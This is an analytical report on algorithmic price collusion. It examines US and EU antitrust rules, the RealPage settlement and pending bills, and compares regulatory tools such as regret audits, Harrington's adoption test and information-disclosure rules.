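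Implicit information exchange in the broad sense contributes to coupling, because sellers could not mislead each other if their prices had no effect on each other's sales. But the exchange that Hartline and colleagues proved unavoidable benefits a learner with vanishing swap regret. The coupled sellers in these simulations have large regret and would earn more by cutting their prices, as two fully optimising sellers in the standard market would eventually do.

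## Laws that restrict information flows between pricing algorithms

In these simulations, sellers reach high prices without agreeing to, which is usually legal in the United States. Lawmakers and prosecutors have responded with rules aimed mainly at software that combines data from competing firms. Hartline and colleagues argue that such rules suppress information exchange that good learning cannot avoid. The texts of the rules mostly do not support this argument, because they restrict shared data and shared software, which the learners in the theorem do not use.

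### The agreement requirement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, so courts look for an agreement. Competitors who agree to fix prices break the law automatically, however reasonable the prices are. In 1993 the Supreme Court described conscious parallelism, in which competitors watch each other and match high prices without agreeing to do so, as "not in itself unlawful".

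Sethi gives two reasons for the distinction. First, coordination is hard to prove from prices alone. If two petrol stations raise their prices on the same morning, they may be coordinating, or fuel may have become more expensive for both. Second, a remedy is hard to design. A court can order firms to stop meeting in secret, but it cannot sensibly order them to stop noticing each other's prices. To prevent that, it would have to set prices itself or restrict their publication, and customers need published prices too.

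In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in *Gibson v. Cendyn* that competing hotels did not make an agreement merely by subscribing to the same price-recommendation service. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

EU law goes somewhat further because it prohibits "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In a concerted practice, firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing, but without reaching an agreement. Each firm must set its own prices independently. It may adapt intelligently to what its rivals do, but it may not have direct or indirect contact with them that removes uncertainty about how each will behave.

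In *Eturas* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice ruled on possible collusion through a shared Lithuanian travel-booking system. The system's operator had sent travel agencies a message announcing a cap on discounts. The court held that judges could presume an agency took part if it knew of the message and did not distance itself from the plan. Two programs that learn only from their own sales have no such contact. According to *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023), no jurisdiction has penalised independent learning algorithms for tacit collusion they reached entirely on their own.

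### What each rule restricts

Hartline and colleagues direct their argument at a Senate bill, two state laws and the federal case against RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| S.232, US Senate | not enacted | pricing algorithms that use rivals' nonpublic data or learned from them |
| AB 325, California | in force since 1 January 2026 | shared pricing algorithms that use competitor data, if there is a conspiracy or coercion |
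| Section 340-b, New York | in force since 15 December 2025 | software that collects data from several landlords and recommends rents |
| RealPage settlement | approved by a federal judge in May 2026 | RealPage's use of landlords' nonpublic data, and some features of its software |

The *Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act of 2025* (S.232), a U.S. Senate bill, would prohibit any pricing algorithm that "uses, incorporates, or was trained with nonpublic competitor data". Data would still count as nonpublic if the competitor's name were removed, but industry reports that reveal no firm's underlying data would be exempt. The penalty would be at least $10,000 a day, or the total price of everything the violator sold using the algorithm.

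The ban would not require proof of an agreement. If competitors used the same prohibited algorithm, a court would presume that they had agreed to restrain trade. A firm that neither developed nor distributed the algorithm could rebut this presumption by showing that it could not reasonably have known about the data. Senator Amy Klobuchar and eight colleagues introduced the bill in January 2025. Hartline and colleagues still listed it as referred to committee in July 2026. It will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

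California's law covers more algorithms but prohibits far fewer uses of them. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 325* (2025) defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any methodology that two or more persons use and that "uses competitor data" to influence a price. The law firm Paul, Weiss points out in *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* that this includes public data. But using such an algorithm is illegal only as part of a conspiracy, or if the user or distributor coerces someone else into adopting a recommended price. Coercion can include withholding a financial benefit or hiding a firm's listings, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 325 (Aguiar-Curry)* (2025).

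The June 2025 version of the bill also covered firms that used a common algorithm and should have known they were taking part in a price-fixing scheme, but the final version does not. The bill's author, Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, said she had revised it to avoid affecting typical business practices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Algorithmic Pricing Restrictions Pass California Legislature* (2025).

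The law also makes it easier to start a lawsuit. A complaint under California's antitrust law now has to make a conspiracy plausible, but does not have to include facts that tend to rule out "the possibility of independent action". In *AB 325 and SB 763*, Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith summarise the law as "same prohibited conduct, new lower pleading standard". That summary is fair for the ban on conspiracies but not for the coercion offence, which does not require an agreement.

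New York's law applies only to housing. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 340-B* reproduces its definition of a "coordinating function", which software performs when it collects prices, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords, processes them by computation, and recommends rents or other lease terms. The law treats a landlord who knowingly or recklessly follows such recommendations as having made an unlawful agreement, even if the landlords never communicated with each other.

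New York's law allows programs that perform only one or two of the three functions. It is therefore narrower than the ban on using AI-driven programs to set rents that the law firm HSF Kramer describes in *New York's prohibition on algorithmic rental pricing programs goes into effect* (2025).

The RealPage settlement binds only one software company, but it is the most detailed of the four. The Justice Department sued in August 2024. RealPage agreed to the settlement in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing, as Fortune (2025) reported, and a judge approved it the following May, according to Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) distinguishes between running the software and training it:

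- When the software recommends a rent, it may not use nonpublic data from other owners' buildings. There is a narrow exception for buildings that lack enough data of their own, which may borrow data from outside their metropolitan area for up to two years.
- Training may use other owners' nonpublic data only if they are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. Even then, data on rents may train only one model, which predicts whether a tenant will renew after receiving an offer.
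- Public data remain available. They include advertised rents and anything a landlord would tell a person who reasonably appears to be a prospective tenant.

RealPage must also change features that could push rents upward. For example, if the software limits how much a recommended rent can change in a day, the limit must be the same for increases and decreases. RealPage may not discourage landlords from rejecting its recommendations, and a court-appointed monitor checks its compliance. Renters had sued separately, and a federal court approved settlements of nearly $360 million in those cases (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

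### Do these rules suppress implicit exchange?

The policy argument that Hartline and colleagues make has three premises:

1. The rules try to suppress implicit information exchange between algorithms.
2. Learning algorithms that fully optimise cannot avoid such exchange.
3. In some markets, algorithms have to optimise to find competitive prices.

They conclude that the rules could prevent the very learning that produces competitive prices.

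The first premise is weak. The second is true in the limited sense that the theorem establishes. The third is plausible, since both sellers in the 2025 pricing example failed to optimise fully and customers paid more than the competitive price.

California permits shared algorithms if there is no conspiracy or coercion, and RealPage can keep selling its software. S.232 would close off confidential data as a channel between algorithms, but not prices or sales. Hartline and colleagues therefore overstate the restrictions when they describe California, New York and the Justice Department as "completely banning algorithms", and S.232 as "banning all communication channels between algorithms".

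Consider two landlords who each run a separate learning program on their own rental records. When landlord A lowers its rents, landlord B receives fewer applications, and B's program responds. This is the kind of exchange the theorem is about. The four rules would treat it as follows:

- **S.232** would permit it. B's application figures reflect A's rents, but B collected them from its own applicants. The bill covers data "derived from" a competitor, and only a very strained reading would turn every firm's sales records into its rivals' data.
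- **AB 325** permits it. Even if both landlords chose the same learning method, neither has conspired with or coerced anyone.
- **New York's law** permits it, because each program collects data from only one landlord.
- **The RealPage settlement** would permit it even if RealPage supplied both programs, provided that each used only its own client's data.

The settlement makes RealPage's software more like the learners in the theorem. The software must base a building's rent mostly on that building's own records and on public information, so less information passes through RealPage's database, though information still passes through rents and vacancies.

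Suppose two landlords rent separate copies of a program from one vendor, which never uses one landlord's data to advise the other. The vendor still collects data from both, processes them and recommends rents to each. On a literal reading, this meets all three parts of New York's definition. A court might read the definition more narrowly, because the law is about agreements not to compete. The landlords could avoid the problem by running the programs themselves.

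New York's definition does not mention confidentiality, so it may also cover a program that reads rents from other landlords' websites. S.232 and the RealPage settlement clearly allow the use of public rents. This difference matters because hiding rivals' prices from learning algorithms can raise prices, as it did in Wu and Zeevi's market.

It is also not always clear which information is confidential. In one experiment by Arslan and colleagues, a seller's own sales revealed its rival's hidden price. S.232 does not specify whether a price that an algorithm reconstructs in this way counts as nonpublic competitor data.

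The argument seems to use "implicit communication" in two senses. Landlords who send their records to the same vendor can influence each other's rents without exchanging a message, and the rules mostly target this kind of influence. The theorem concerns the influence between landlords who share nothing but compete for the same tenants. Hartline and colleagues recommend closer scrutiny of shared vendors and of data flows that combine competitors' sensitive information, which is close to what these rules provide.

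Limits on data can still make learning harder, because landlords lack the full feedback that the theorem's learners have. A landlord who lets a flat for $2,000 does not know whether it would have let for $2,100. Records from similar flats help to answer that question, and without them the landlord has to experiment, which is slower. This is a reason to ask how much useful information a data limit removes, but it does not show that the limit makes full optimisation impossible.

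### Wording that would reach it

Hartline and colleagues also object to "requiring algorithmic independence". None of the four rules imposes a general duty of independence. A future law could, and its effect would depend on what independence meant.

Under Sethi's strict economic definition, a firm acts independently if it "would have done the same no matter what" its rivals' strategies were. A law based on this definition would prohibit implicit exchange, but it would also prohibit a hotel from cutting its rates after losing guests to a cheaper hotel. No competitive firm could obey it, whether a person or a program set its prices.

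The EU's standard of independence is less strict. It allows firms to adapt to each other but prohibits contact between them, so the learners in the theorem would comply.

The theorem matters most for a rule between these two, such as the ban on valuable information discussed earlier, which would let sellers respond to their rivals but not gain from doing so. A fully optimising seller could not always obey this ban, but none of the four rules includes such a ban.

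Some other legislation comes closer to covering implicit exchange. A separate New York bill, available as LegiPlex's *New York Preventing the Algorithmic Facilitation of Rental Housing Cartels Act*, defines "consciously parallel pricing coordination" as a tacit agreement between landlords to "raise, lower, change, maintain, or manipulate pricing". If a court treated the mutual adjustments of two learning programs as a tacit agreement, this definition could cover them. Even competitive adjustments would then be suspect, because the definition includes "lower" and "change".

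In July 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice proposed a settlement with Willow Bridge, a property manager that used RealPage's software. The *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) bars Willow Bridge from agreeing "expressly or tacitly" with other landlords or managers to use a particular pricing product. This term concerns the choice of software, so it would not prevent Willow Bridge from responding to its rivals' rents.

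California's new pleading standard might indirectly discourage implicit exchange of information. If two learning algorithms raised rents together, renters who sued would no longer have to allege facts that tended to rule out independent action. They would still have to plausibly allege a conspiracy, and eventually prove it. But lawsuits are expensive even for defendants who win, and a successful plaintiff can recover three times its losses. Some firms might therefore avoid algorithms whose prices move closely with a rival's.

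### The case for limiting shared data

The simplest argument for these limits is that an algorithm should not be allowed to do what a human intermediary is forbidden to do. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes a 2017 suggestion by Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting head of the Federal Trade Commission, to replace the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". If Bob is not allowed to collect confidential pricing plans from every firm in a market and then tell each firm what to charge, an algorithm probably should not be either.

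The analogy to Bob works well for a vendor that combines confidential data and recommends prices to competitors. It does not apply to the learners in the theorem, because they have no such intermediary.

In its case against RealPage and Willow Bridge, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) argued that landlords who licensed the software and shared confidential data were likely to align their prices, and knew this. Critics also cited remarks by RealPage executives. The committee quotes one who told landlords that "there is greater good in everybody succeeding" than in competing in a way that keeps the whole industry down. Sethi quotes another who, when asked about the software's role in a 14.5 per cent rise in Nashville's rents, replied, "I think it's driving it, quite honestly". These remarks show what the company hoped or believed, but not how much of the increase the software caused.

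Lawmakers also want to close a gap in the agreement requirement. The committee notes that a firm could follow a vendor's recommendations and take part in anticompetitive pricing without realising it. Without a conspiracy, there would be no violation. New York's law addresses this by treating reckless use of coordinating software as an agreement, and S.232 would address it through its presumption. California largely kept the agreement requirement.

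Economic theory gives some support to rules that single out shared vendors. Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal (2026) compared sellers who design their own pricing algorithms with sellers who all use one designed by a third party. In their model, sharing information makes prices respond more strongly to changes in any seller's demand and move more closely together. Both effects, and the expected harm to customers, are larger when the third party designs the algorithm. Information sharing also lowers total welfare, which includes sellers' profits, in the third-party case but raises it when sellers design their own algorithms.

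This suggests that who designs the algorithm matters as much as whose data it uses. The ban in S.232 would cover a firm's own algorithm as well as a shared one. A lawmaker who cared only about customers might accept that, but counting the sellers' gains too would be a reason to concentrate on shared vendors.

### Harrington's objections

The economist Joseph Harrington criticises limits on data sharing for reasons that do not depend on the theorem. In *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law* (2025), he agrees that existing law is inadequate but finds that recently proposed remedies neglect the benefits of third-party pricing and may not prevent the harm. Hartline and colleagues cite this article and a later one whose title includes the words "the solution is not restrictions on data sharing", and they present their theorem as further support for his critique.

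The benefits of outside pricing software come from scale. Harrington (2026), in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*, explains that a specialist company has data from many clients, can afford a team of data scientists, and can recover the cost of a better algorithm by licensing it widely. Its software can follow changes in demand faster than a hotel could alone, so a hotel might subscribe and hand over its data even if none of its competitors did.

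Harrington disputes an argument plaintiffs often make, that a firm would share confidential data only if its rivals had agreed to do the same. He also doubts that subscribers learn much about each other. If the vendor's algorithm is complicated and returns only a recommended price, a hotel can hardly infer its competitors' bookings from that price. If he is right, S.232's presumption is too strong, because shared data would be weak evidence of an agreement.

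Prices can rise even if subscribers don't learn each other's secrets. Harrington describes models in which the vendor chooses prices that maximise its clients' combined profits, while making sure that each client still wants to subscribe. In these models, better software makes higher prices possible. Suppose that following demand closely is worth $8 a night to a hotel. If the software adds a markup, the hotel could cancel its subscription and undercut the other subscribers, but it would lose the $8, so it stays as long as undercutting would gain it less than that. If the software were worth only $3 a night, the vendor would have to choose a smaller markup.

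A limit on data would not necessarily stop a vendor from raising its clients' prices, because the vendor could add a markup to each client's price using only that client's records and public information. Harrington distinguishes three sources of harm: an agreement to fix prices, an agreement to exchange information, and a vendor that raises prices without its clients' knowledge. Limits on data most directly address agreements to exchange information. The RealPage settlement goes further, because it also makes recommendations easier to reject and requires symmetrical limits on price changes.

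In Harrington's own model, a data limit that made the software less useful would also reduce the markup that clients would tolerate. This complicates his objection, because customers could gain from the smaller markup even as firms lost some efficiency. Which effect is larger would vary between markets. Harrington also cites an empirical study by Assad and colleagues, which found that a third party's algorithm raised petrol prices in Germany.

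### Does existing law already cover algorithms?

Sethi argues that new laws are unnecessary because the Sherman Act already covers algorithmic tacit collusion. He divides it into three kinds. Programmers can write a rule that rewards and punishes rivals for their prices, separate learning algorithms can discover such a strategy themselves, or competitors can delegate their pricing to the same vendor.

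Sethi argues that courts can overcome the problems of proof and remedy when an algorithm sets prices. Although a court cannot inspect a manager's thoughts, experts can read a program or test how it responds to a price cut. A court can also order a firm to stop using a collusive algorithm without setting prices itself or hiding them from customers. Sethi concludes that such an algorithm is the "extra something" that turns lawful parallel pricing into an unlawful tacit agreement. He rejects the idea that an agreement requires confidential data, joint decisions or shared intent.

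Courts have not adopted this theory, and *Gibson v. Cendyn* weighs against it where competitors share a vendor. In a case about Project Nessie, an Amazon pricing algorithm, a federal court allowed the Federal Trade Commission's claim to proceed. But the court treated the algorithm as Amazon's own decision, so the claim depended on showing anticompetitive intent under a different law, the Federal Trade Commission Act. Sethi acknowledges that most scholars also think the Sherman Act does not cover separate learning algorithms.

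The July 2026 theorem does not refute Sethi's assumption that an algorithm's collusive features are unnecessary to its legitimate benefits. Valuable information is sometimes inseparable from full optimisation, but Sethi wants to prohibit strategies of reward and punishment, which the learner in the theorem does not need. That learner could profit from information about its opponent and still satisfy his test.

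His approach has a different weakness. He writes that prohibiting collusive algorithms would have no error costs, but this holds only if tests can reliably tell punishment from competition. Tests for punishment would miss the coupled learners that reach high prices without memory of what their rivals did. They could also flag innocent sellers, because an ordinary reply to a price cut can look like punishment, as it did in the experiment by Arslan and colleagues.

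## Rules that test outcomes or design the information

A regulator could check whether each seller charged the prices that earned it the most, given its rivals' prices, without having to decide whether two algorithms exchanged information. A seller that keeps its price high as part of a collusive arrangement should fail this check, because it could have earned more by undercutting. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) turned this idea into a statistical audit in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*. In their July 2026 paper, Hartline and colleagues contrast the audit with the bans they use their theorem to criticise.

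The audit and a ban on valuable information can give opposite results. In the two-state example, the fully optimising learner would violate the ban because it profits from information, and Multiplicative Weights would comply because it does not. However, only Multiplicative Weights would fail a strict audit, because it has swap regret and the fully optimising learner does not.

### How the audit works

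Calibrated regret is another name for swap regret. For a seller, it is the gain per round from the best rule $\sigma$ for replacing prices:

$$R(c)=\max_{\sigma}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\pi^t}\Bigl[(\sigma(p)-c)\,x^t(\sigma(p))-(p-c)\,x^t(p)\Bigr].$$

Here $c$ is the seller's cost per unit, $\pi^t$ the probabilities with which its algorithm chose among prices in round $t$, and $x^t(p)$ the amount it would have sold at price $p$ in that round, given its rivals' prices. The audit has five steps:

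1. The seller keeps a transcript. For every round, it records the probability of each price, the price its algorithm drew and the amount it sold.
2. The auditor estimates what each price would have sold by dividing actual sales by the probability of the price charged, as bandit learners do.
3. For each price, the auditor finds the substitute that would have earned the most, then adds up the gains.
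4. The auditor usually knows only a range for the seller's cost, and therefore uses the cost within that range that makes the regret smallest.
5. The auditor adds a margin of error. The seller passes if the total is at most twice a target level of regret.

The auditor needs neither the algorithm's code nor the rivals' prices. Hartline and colleagues prefer records from real use to laboratory tests, because a seller could design an algorithm to hide its collusion during tests, much as Volkswagen designed cars to hide their emissions.

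Sellers may use private information if each price they charge is the best available when they charge it, so a hotel can pass while charging more on weekdays. Testing only for external regret would miss some violations, because it compares a seller's earnings with what any single price would have earned. In one of the paper's examples, seller 1 has a cost of 0.1 and can recognise customers who value both products at no more than 0.5. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, which is also seller 2's price. Under the paper's demand formula, seller 1 earns about 0.178 per round, slightly more than any single price would earn, so it has no external regret. But it would earn 0.013 more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66.

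The auditor can find out how much a seller would have sold at a given price only if the seller sometimes charges that price. The 2024 audit therefore requires the seller to give every price a minimum probability in every round. A seller can do this by picking a price at random in a small share of rounds and running its usual algorithm in the rest. With 15 prices and a minimum of 0.1 per cent each, it picks at random in 1.5 per cent of rounds. This raises its regret by at most 1.5 per cent of the highest price, and its algorithm takes about 1.5 per cent longer to learn. A lower minimum would reduce both effects, but halving it roughly quadruples the number of rounds the auditor needs.

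### Prices the seller never charges

Some sellers have ordinary reasons to avoid certain prices, such as a shop that charges 2.99 and never 3.00. In 2025, Hartline and colleagues changed the audit so that such sellers can pass, assuming only that a higher price never sells more. For a price the seller never charges, the auditor assumes the same sales as at the nearest lower price it does charge. If there is none, the auditor assumes that every customer would have bought. These assumptions give the highest regret compatible with the data.

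An invented example shows who passes. One customer arrives per round, the seller's cost is 2, and it can charge 3, 6, 8 or 10. A customer buys with probability 0.7 at a price of 6, 0.6 at 8 and 0.4 at 10, so these prices earn 2.80, 3.60 and 3.20 on average. The target regret is 0.1, which means that a seller passes with a total of up to 0.2. Suppose that the estimates are exact and the margin of error is 0.05:

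| Seller | Charges 6 | Charges 8 | Charges 10 | Highest compatible regret | Total with margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0.06 | 0.11 | pass |
| B | 5% | 5% | 90% | 0.40 | 0.45 | fail |
| C | 5% | 95% | never | 1.24 | 1.29 | fail |

A's regret comes entirely from its experiments. B loses 0.40 every time it charges 10 instead of 8. C charges the best price even more often than A, but it fails because it never tried 10. Its records therefore don't show whether it would have sold as much at 10 as at 8, which would have earned 4.80 per round.

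None of the three ever charges 3. The 2024 audit would have required them to, but the refined version doesn't, because a price of 3 would earn only 1 even if everyone bought.

C's failure is a false alarm, but Hartline and colleagues proved that no auditor can avoid all such cases. Two markets with different demand at 10 would produce identical records for C, so nobody could tell from them whether its regret was high. They put the burden on the seller to show that it is competitive.

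### Objections to the audit

The audit may need an impractical amount of data. In this example, the paper's formula requires about 3.6 billion rounds to reduce the margin of error to 0.05 at 95 per cent confidence. At one price change an hour, that would take more than 400,000 years. The formula is cautious because it has to hold however the market changes. In a market as stable as this one, a million rounds would usually bring the estimate within a few hundredths of the true value. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge the problem, recommend the audit for online markets with very frequent sales, and leave a better bound as an open question.

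The regulator may also not know a firm's costs. If it could not rule out that B's cost was 4, B would pass the test, because 8 and 10 would then be equally profitable and B's regret would be only 0.05.

Hartline and colleagues found the same problem in simulations with Q-learners that have no memory. Two sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the equilibrium prices of 0.50 and 0.55. Seller 1's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost, twice the example threshold of 0.006, but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3, because 0.60 is the best available reply to 0.65 for a seller with that cost. This comparison leaves out the margin of error. With the margin included, seller 1 would fail at any assumed cost, because it experimented too rarely for a million rounds to make the margin small enough.

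They reply that regulators should investigate what costs are reasonable in the market, and that vendors could be required to log the costs their clients enter. They add that human sellers can also collude by acting as if their costs were higher, so the problem is not specific to algorithms.

A seller can fail the audit even if it is maximising its long-run profit. For example, it may keep its price high because a cut would start a price war. This counts as collusion in the 2024 paper, since the seller is not choosing its best reply to its rivals' current prices. That seems right when the seller is avoiding a price war. But a new shop that charges very little to attract regular customers would also fail, because it gives up current profit, even though its customers benefit.

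Sellers with poor software can also fail the test. Hartline and colleagues respond that good algorithms are readily available and that a profit-seeking firm has no sound reason to use a bad one. That standard is fair for a large retailer but demanding for the many firms that still use simple pricing rules.

### Harm that regret does not reveal

*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes conduct that could pass the audit and still do harm. In the first-price auctions it studies, part of each bid varies for reasons that public information cannot explain. If this part moves together across bidders, the auctioneer earns less, even though each bidder's own bids look exactly as they would under competition. For example, if two bidders each bid a random amount between 0 and 1, the higher bid averages 2/3 when they bid independently and only 1/2 when their bids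 are always identical. An auditor who checks each bidder's bids separately cannot detect this, however much data there is.

Bidders linked in this way have swap regret, but so do honest bidders whose bids are equally erratic. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, the link never raised regret above that of the honest bidders, so an auditor who tolerates enough regret to pass the honest bidders would also pass the linked ones. Xu and colleagues have not proved that this holds in general, and it depends on the unexplained variation being noise. If the bidders responded optimally to whatever links them, their extra profit would disappear.

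The link can arise without an agreement. In an experiment with 20 language models that did not communicate, the unexplained parts of the bids were weakly correlated (0.053) between copies of the same model with different instructions, and almost uncorrelated between different models.

Comparing bidders with each other exposes the link in simulations. The link is harder to detect in real markets, where honest bidders' bids also move together. In data from auctions on the Ethereum blockchain, a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate could detect only correlations above a threshold, which ranged from 0.50 to 0.81 depending on how the researchers cleaned the data. Xu and colleagues suggest that regulators instead count how many independent decision-makers a market really has.

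### A test for shared algorithms

When competitors use the same vendor, a regulator can look at how prices change as more of them sign up. *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement* (Harrington, 2024) showed that if firms agreed to adopt a vendor's algorithm, the adopters' average price should rise with the share of firms that adopt. If each firm decided independently, the average should not depend on that share.

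The difference comes from what the vendor can charge for. In Harrington's model, demand keeps changing and only the vendor's algorithm can adjust prices to match, so a firm without the algorithm keeps its price fixed. Firms with an agreement adopt the algorithm together or not at all, so the vendor maximises their joint profit, as a cartel manager would. The most profitable price for them rises as fewer firms remain outside to undercut them.

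A firm that decides independently will pay at most the difference between its profit with the algorithm and its profit without it. If the vendor built a markup into the algorithm's prices, adopters would earn more, but a firm that stayed out and undercut them would gain even more, so firms would pay less for the algorithm. The vendor does better by keeping the average price competitive and charging for the algorithm's ability to adjust prices to demand.

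With the values Harrington uses in his graphs, his formulas give these average prices:

| Share of firms that adopt | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent adoption: all firms | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| Agreement: adopters | 97 | 113 | 142 |
| Agreement: non-adopters | 89 | 94 | 105 |

The table suggests two other tests: whether non-adopters' prices also rise, and whether adopters charge more than non-adopters. Harrington considers them less reliable because non-adopters may take time to respond, and adopters with low costs might charge less than non-adopters even under an agreement.

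In this model, firms always charge the price the algorithm recommends. In *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party’s Pricing Algorithm*, Harrington and Ortner (2025) let firms override the recommendation, but the vendor can refuse to serve firms that do. The average price under independent adoption is still competitive, although prices respond more strongly to demand than they would if each firm had designed its own algorithm. The vendor charges a fixed fee in both models, so the result may not hold if the vendor takes a share of revenue instead.

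To apply the test, a regulator needs to know which firms adopted the algorithm and what they charged, in a period or a set of markets where the adoption rate varied. The data must also cover a representative range of demand. If they cover only periods of high demand, adopters' prices will rise with the adoption rate even without an agreement, because wider adoption makes prices respond more to demand. Also, if firms with high costs adopt first, the average price may fall as others join, which would hide an agreement.

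Assad and colleagues used publicly available data to run the test on German petrol stations. Harrington reports that adopters charged more on average when more stations had adopted. This is consistent with an agreement but does not prove one, since algorithms that had learned to keep prices high without one might produce the same pattern.

Harrington also describes testing the algorithm directly by feeding it many levels of demand and comparing its prices at different adoption rates. If firms adopt the algorithm independently, wider adoption raises prices only when demand is above average. If wider adoption raises prices at nearly every level of demand, the vendor probably designed the algorithm for an agreement. A vendor could change its algorithm to escape either test, but it would then earn less from its clients. Harrington had worked for a defendant in a case about hotel pricing software,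 though he states that nobody funded the study.

### Choosing what information to release

Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing*, propose regulating what algorithms are told about the market. They simulated two Q-learning sellers with identical products, where the cheaper seller wins every customer. In each round demand is high or low with equal probability. The sellers can see each other's previous prices but not the current demand. A third party knows the demand and follows one of three rules:

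- it reveals nothing;
- it always reveals the truth;
- it always reports high demand truthfully but sometimes reports low demand as high, a rule known as upper censorship.

Wang and Ye also varied how much weight the sellers put on future profits, from 0.50 to 0.99 of the weight on the current round's, and ran 1,000 simulations for each setting. They reported profits but not how average prices responded. Sellers earned more with full disclosure than with none when they put little weight on the future, and less when they put a lot of weight on it.

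Standard theory predicts the opposite. Undercutting is most tempting when sellers know that demand is high, so impatient sellers should collude more easily when they don't know the level of demand. Patient sellers can resist the temptation, so they should gain from knowing demand and matching their prices to it. In this market, the predicted effect of the information should change direction when sellers put a weight of about 0.59 on future profits. The algorithms also reversed the theory's prediction in the standard pricing model with differentiated products. Wang and Ye attribute the reversal to Q-learning itself, but they do not identify the mechanism.

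Upper censorship with the right share of false reports was more profitable than full disclosure at every weight, which matches the theory. Sellers would therefore welcome this rule, but their customers probably would not.

Wang and Ye conclude that prohibiting information sharing may backfire, because withholding information raised the profits of patient algorithms, which put more weight on the future. They recommend that regulators instead choose what intermediaries disclose. The simulations only partly support this, because they vary what sellers know about demand, whereas S.232 would restrict rivals' confidential data, and the sellers see each other's past prices under every rule. A regulator would also need to know how patient the algorithms are, because a rule that lowers the profits of patient sellers can raise those of impatient ones.

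### What regulators need to know

The three approaches require different information and risk different mistakes:

| | What the regulator must observe | Harm it could miss | Harmless firms it could burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret audit | one seller's prices, sales and price probabilities, and a narrow range for its costs | high prices that a plausible higher cost would explain; linked bids | sellers that experiment too little, use simple software or invest in future customers |
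| Adoption test | who adopted the algorithm, what they charged, and how adoption varied | high prices without an agreement; agreements that also bind every non-adopter | adopters whose costs or demand rose as adoption spread |
| Disclosure rules | demand, and how the algorithms respond to information about it | collusion that survives every disclosure rule | firms that need the withheld information to follow demand |

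The audit best suits sellers that run their own learning algorithms, because it lets them profit from information as long as they use it fully. The adoption test suits shared vendors and needs much less data. Disclosure rules are the furthest from practical use, because the best rule depends on details of the algorithms that regulators rarely know.

A regulator could also combine the first two. Harrington suggests using his test to find markets that deserve an investigation, and the regulator could then audit individual sellers there. Hartline and colleagues show that if a seller has not recorded its price probabilities, an auditor can estimate them from how often each price appeared over a short period, provided that the algorithm changes the probabilities slowly.
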